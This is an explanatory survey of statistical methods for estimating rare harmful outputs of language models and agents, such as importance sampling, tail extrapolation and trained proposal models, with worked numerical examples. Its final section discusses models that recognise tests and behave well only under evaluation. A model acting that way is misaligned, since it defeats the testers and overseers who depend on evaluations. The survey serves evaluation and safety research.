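A chatbot can run in a test exactly as it runs for its users, whereas a car's test needs simulated streets and physics. The test requests still have to match those that users send. Users send so many requests that even very rare failures matter. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, answering a million requests a day, produces one harmful reply a day on average.

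A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and usually draws the next one at random according to these probabilities. An agent is a language model that also acts through tools, for example by running commands on a computer. It writes the commands as text, and the tools' output becomes part of its input.

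Chance can therefore enter through the input, through the model's own sampling, or through both. If P0(c) is the probability of request c in use, the overall failure probability is

p = Σ P0(c) · P(failure | c).

Most studies hold one source of chance fixed and estimate the other.

The event is often yes-or-no, such as whether an agent deleted an important file, with no score to guide a search. But the tester can often read the exact probability of every token, which makes importance weights easy to compute.

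### A weight with 200 factors

The weight of an output y is a product over its tokens:

w(y) = Π p(yₜ | earlier tokens) / q(yₜ | earlier tokens),

where p is the original model and q the proposal. Small mismatches compound quickly. Suppose that each of 200 tokens is a choice between two words that the original model considers equally likely, and that none of these choices affects the failure. If the proposal picks the first word 60% of the time, that word has a weight of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and the other has 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. The average squared weight per token is

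0.6 × 0.83² + 0.4 × 1.25² ≈ 1.0417,

and 1.0417 to the power of 200 is about 3,500. The tester needs roughly 3,500 times as many outputs as with a proposal that left these words alone. A typical output, with 120 first words and 80 second words, has a weight of 0.018 although the average weight is 1, so most estimates come out far too low. With a shift to 55% instead of 60%, the multiplier is only 7.5.

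### Random inputs and a fixed response

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, began with a simple version of the problem, estimating the probability that a model's next token matched a given target. The models always produced the most probable next token, so only the input was random. Each input was a string of 21 to 34 tokens, most of them drawn independently from a list such as English words or fragments of Python code.

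The models had only one, two or four layers, so Wu and Hilton could run 4.3 billion random inputs for each reference measurement. They chose targets with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000 and allowed each method 65,536 model calls. Naive sampling with that budget would find the most common target 0.66 times on average. The reference measurements were also imprecise for the rarest targets, which occur about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, giving a relative error of nearly 50%.

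Two of the methods used importance sampling. One changed the probabilities at each input position separately, using gradients to favour tokens that raised the target's score. The other used a Markov chain that replaced one token at a time, so it could find tokens that mattered in combination. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

The other two methods extrapolated from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) on ordinary inputs, without searching for an input that produced the target. The better of the two split each input's activations into two uncorrelated parts, then paired every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 inputs into 4.3 billion artificial combinations, some of which may produce the target even if none of the original inputs did. The method assumes the two parts are independent,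 and its estimate is wrong to the extent that they are not.

Importance sampling was more accurate, but Wu and Hilton give a case in which it must fail. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code designed to be impossible to reverse, nobody can find an input that yields a particular code. The code's probability is still easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

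The scores make all the methods look somewhat more accurate than they are, because the researchers first adjusted each method's estimates using a correction curve fitted to other targets whose probabilities they knew. A tester facing an unknown probability may have no such curve.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) keeps the same setting but applies multilevel splitting to the activations. Splitting is hard to apply to text because text changes in jumps, while activations can change in small steps. The estimate depends on how well a fitted distribution matches the activations from real inputs.

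### From a thousand requests to a hundred thousand

A language model usually receives far more requests in use than a test set contains. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the test set to this larger number of requests. For each test request, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response sampled from the model shows the unwanted behaviour. They then fit a line to the ten highest values, on a scale where extreme-value theory predicts a straight tail.

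The logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose that the top 1% of 1,000 test requests have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in a million, and the top 0.1% at least 1 in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, it reaches −2.67 for the worst of 10,000 requests, a probability of about 1 in 460, and −1.78 for the worst of 100,000, about 1 in 60. A tester who drew one reply to each of the 1,000 requests would probably have seen nothing wrong.

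Jones and colleagues made such forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and checked them on 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, while their method did so 34% of the time.

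Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which a computer can calculate in a single pass. The model could convey the same information in many other sentences. In a smaller experiment with repeated sampling, the tail was also often close to straight.

The method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. Users who adapt their requests to the model's replies would break that assumption. Jones and colleagues could also check extrapolations only up to a factor of about 1,000.

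### Sampling from an altered model

Forecasts of this kind need an elicitation probability for each request, and measuring one by brute force takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests from five openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. Across 10,000 sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests.

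Another language model judged the replies, and its mistakes could inflate the second figure. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would find at least one "harmful" reply to 63% of the requests even if the tested model produced no harmful replies.

To reduce the computation needed, Angell and colleagues sample from a proposal made by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations, which makes the event more common. They can vary the size of the vector, mix in a share of the original model's probabilities at every token, and switch back to the original model partway through the reply. They choose these settings with a version of the cross-entropy method, using a tenth of the requests.

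Switching back to the original model partway through a reply leaves fewer weights that differ from 1. In the two-word example, switching after 20 tokens would cut the multiplier from 3,500 to 2.3, because the other 180 tokens would have a weight of 1. This works well for events that depend mostly on the opening of a reply. Mixing in the original model at every token gives weaker protection than drawing a fixed share of whole runs from it. With a 10% share at every token, each token's weight is at most 10, but the product of 200 weights is capped only at 10^200.

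Most estimates from 1,000 replies per request agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. Angell and colleagues report a 10- to 20-fold reduction in the number of replies needed, and say that 500 can be enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The comparison is rough at that probability because 10,000 ordinary replies contain only one event on average. Angell and colleagues also excluded requests whose ordinary replies contained no event. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, this removes 37% of requests and makes the ordinary-reply estimates for the rest 58% too high on average.

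Rewording a request without changing its meaning could shift the estimated probability of a rare output by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose from 1.4 in 10 million to 1.4 in 1,000 with the worst of 25 rewordings. Ordinary sampling supported the highest estimates but can't confirm the lowest, which could instead result from under-coverage.

Angell and colleagues then used some of the reworded requests to accurately predict the worst risk among the others. But they divided the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request would usually have ended up in both groups, and predicting the risk of a new kind of request would be harder.

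### Rewriting a text from a random point

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a Markov chain that needs no separate proposal model. At each step, the chain cuts a finished text at a random point, has the original model write a new ending, and keeps either the new text or the old one. Because the original model wrote both, its probabilities cancel and the choice depends only on the texts' scores. A chain that favours high scores always accepts a higher-scoring text, and at a strength of 1 it accepts a text that scores 2 points lower with probability exp(−2), or about 14%. Dorman and colleagues combine chains of several strengths and reweight the texts to recover the original distribution.

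The experiments used TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. One score measured reading difficulty from word and sentence length. The chains and direct sampling each generated about 400 million tokens, but the chains reached far rarer scores. Doubling the length of the chains changed some estimates for the rarest scores by nearly 100%, so those estimates are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

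Many of the hardest texts repeated one syllable dozens of times, and the reading formula treats such a string as one very long word. The model assigned these texts surprisingly high probabilities, a failure that few testers would have anticipated.

The method needs the model's completions and a score that changes gradually, but not the model's parameters. Yang and colleagues tried it on a yes-or-no event, whether a given token appears in a ten-token text, and used the model's average log-probability for that token as the score. The estimates were good for an event with a probability of 6 in 10,000 and acceptable at 1 in 100,000. For three events with probabilities of 1.8 in a million or less, there were no occurrences in 128,000 texts, even though the chains had passed the usual convergence test. Yang and colleagues did not tune the method to each event.

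### Training the proposal

Yang and colleagues' own method, Iterative Unalignment, changes the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, to turn a copy of the model into the proposal:

1. Draw 128 texts from the current proposal, starting with the original model.
2. Compute two quantities for each text: a surrogate S, which is higher when the event is closer, and a penalty R for departing from the original model.
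3. Adjust the parameters to raise the average of S − λR.
4. Increase λ if the importance weights have become too uneven, and reduce it if they are more even than necessary.
5. After 300 rounds, draw fresh texts and compute the usual importance-sampling estimate.

For the appearance of a target token, S is the log-probability that the proposal gives the token, averaged over positions. It guides the search even when no text contains the token. Only the search uses this surrogate, and the event is still defined by whether the token appears.

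The penalty adds up, over all positions in the text, the divergence

Σ q(u) log( q(u)/p(u) ),

where u runs over every token in the vocabulary. This is the reverse of the divergence that the cross-entropy method approximately minimises. Yang and colleagues chose it because a batch of texts can measure it. The variance depends mostly on texts that a batch seldom contains, while the reverse divergence depends on texts that the proposal does produce. It discourages the proposal from concentrating on a few of them, but it can't recover a kind of event that the surrogate ignores.

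An example shows why the penalty matters. Suppose the target token has a chance of 1 in a billion at each of 50 positions, or 5 in 100 million overall. Texts from the original model that contain the token nearly always contain it exactly once. A proposal that raises the chance to 2% at each position produces the token in 64% of texts, and exactly once in 37%. Its total penalty is about 16. A proposal that raises the chance to 20% produces the token in nearly every text, but exactly once in only 1 text in 5,600, and its total penalty is about 180. A sample of 128 texts from the second proposal would almost always contain none with exactly one occurrence, so the estimate would be far too low.

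The method adjusts λ to reach a target effective sample size. While fewer than 10% of texts contain the event, the target is 0.5% of the batch size. After that, the method computes the effective sample size only over the texts that contain the event, and the target is 10% of their number.

### How well the trained proposals did

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. Of these events, 246 were the appearance of one token in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. Some had probabilities as low as 1 in a billion.

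The reference values for these events come from adding up the probabilities that the model gave a token at each position until its first appearance. Every text therefore contributes to the estimate for every token, even if the token never appears in it. With about a million texts, this method estimated a probability of 4 in a billion to within 0.74%. Naive sampling would need several trillion texts for the same precision. The method works because the event is the appearance of a single token, so it could not be used to estimate how often an agent deletes a database.

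GPT-2 Small was tested on 50-token texts and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. About 1,100 texts from the trained proposal were enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 92 million texts for naive sampling. Including training, the new method took about 37 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with more than 24 days for naive sampling. In this range of probabilities, the average speedup was over 800-fold at every reported text length and accuracy.

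With only 128 texts sampled after training, the 95th-percentile error for GPT-2 events below 1 in 10 million averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude. For an event with a probability of 1 in 100 million, errors up to that size put the estimate between about 1 in 1.5 billion and 1 in 7 million. Such an estimate can distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, but it can't show whether a repair has halved the failure rate.

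The method requires training, which makes it a poor choice for more common events. The table covers events in which three given tokens appear in order within ten tokens. Each method had to get 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten.

| Event probability | Texts, naive sampling | Texts, trained proposal | Gain in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 in 10,000 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4 |
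| 3.0 in 100,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| 5.8 in a million | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
| 1.3 in a million | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

When the three tokens could appear in any order, the gain for the rarest event fell to 11-fold, because the proposal had to cover every order. Gemma-2 also needed about four times as many texts as GPT-2 Small for single-token events of similar rarity. Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2's larger vocabulary may be responsible.

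Trained proposals that could change only the activations or the final token scores did worse, so being able to change parameters throughout the model evidently helps.

Both models are far smaller than current commercial ones, and 50 tokens is about two sentences. The surrogates also fitted their events unusually well. In a preliminary test, the error grew when Yang and colleagues used a proposal trained for one token to estimate events that also involved other tokens. To estimate the probability that an agent issues a destructive command, they suggest a surrogate based on a necessary step, such as writing the delete command. They have not tested this on an agent, and without a reference value a tester could not easily tell whether the proposal had missed other ways the agent could cause the same damage.

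### Language models inside probabilistic programs

A probabilistic program can treat a language model as one of its random choices:

```
text = the prompt
repeat 50 times:
    next = a token drawn from the language model, given text
    add next to text
require text contains the target token
```

The last line conditions the program on failure, so the normalising constant is again the failure probability. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew et al., 2023) introduced LLaMPPL, a language for writing such programs and running them with a particle method.

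Here the particles are partial texts, and the method again needs an early sign of which to copy. Wu and Hilton note that in their setting, where the input tokens are independent, the approach of Lew and colleagues has no advantage over naive sampling.

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo guides sampling toward failures with a "twist" function, which scores each partial text by how likely it is to lead to one. The ideal twist is the exact probability of failure given the partial text. Computing it requires summing over all possible continuations, and GPT-2 Small has about 10^47 of them for ten tokens. Before the first token, the ideal twist equals the overall failure probability, which is what the tester is trying to estimate.

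Stephen Zhao and colleagues (2024) train a network to approximate the twist. Yang and colleagues object that, for a yes-or-no event, this training needs examples of the event, which are scarce when the event is rare. They tried a version without training, which scored each partial text by looking two tokens ahead. On ten events with probabilities between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion, it was 0.87 times as efficient as naive sampling. The repeated copying had left only a few different openings among the particles. This result doesn't show how well a trained twist would do.

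*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) uses the model's internal representations to measure progress toward a rare output. For one prompt, direct sampling put the probability of the output at 9.1 in 100,000. Ten versions of the method, which used different layers and other settings, gave average estimates between 5.0 and 12.4 in 100,000. These estimates agree well for a rare event, though direct sampling is still practical at this probability.

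### Describing an agent's work

An equivalent of a scenario program for an agent would describe the tasks, files, tools and people that the agent meets. An invented example might begin:

```
task = a job drawn from a list of office tasks
backup = true with probability 0.9, otherwise false
repeat until the agent stops:
    action = text drawn from the agent, given everything so far
    result = the simulated computer's response to action
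```

None of the main studies here specifies an agent's working conditions this way. Wu and Hilton specify their inputs exactly, but those inputs are strings of mostly unrelated tokens. Jones and colleagues had a language model generate 100,000 requests for each test. They also generated 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that set a model's role) and forecast how often a model would choose answers such as seeking power. These requests and prompts are varied, but how often each kind appears depends on the model that generated them, not on records of use.

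Angell and colleagues propose simulating the user in conversations with several turns. The user's part would cancel out of the importance weight, as a driving simulator's does, so the weight would depend only on the tested model's tokens. The same would hold for a simulated computer.

Even so, the weight for an agent that writes 20,000 tokens is a product of 20,000 factors. In the two-word example, shifting a word's probability from 50% to 51% at every token multiplies the number of runs needed by about 3,000, nearly as much as shifting it to 60% over 200 tokens. A proposal for long tasks would have to change the agent's behaviour only at the few moments that matter, as Feng and colleagues did with traffic.

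### Models that can recognise a test

A description of an agent's work also has to be realistic enough that the agent can't tell it from real use. Wu and Hilton discuss the possibility of a model that looks for signs of a test and behaves well only when it finds them. Tests of such a model would cover almost none of the conditions it meets in real use.

Wu and Hilton suggest an input distribution wide enough to give every possible real input some probability. Suppose that one generated input in a million is indistinguishable from real use, and that the model fails on 1 in 100 of those and on no others. The failure probability is then 1 in 100 million under the wide distribution but 1 in 100 in real use. The tester should therefore treat any clearly positive estimate as a warning, not the failure rate in real use. They add that the definition of failure must be strict enough that the model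 could not meet it by accident.

Naive sampling would need about 300 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing one such failure, so this approach depends on methods that can find or extrapolate to very rare inputs. Methods that hold the prompt fixed can't help if the prompt reveals that it is a test. Changing the model's activations or parameters doesn't solve this problem, because the importance weights convert the result back to the original model's behaviour on the same prompt.
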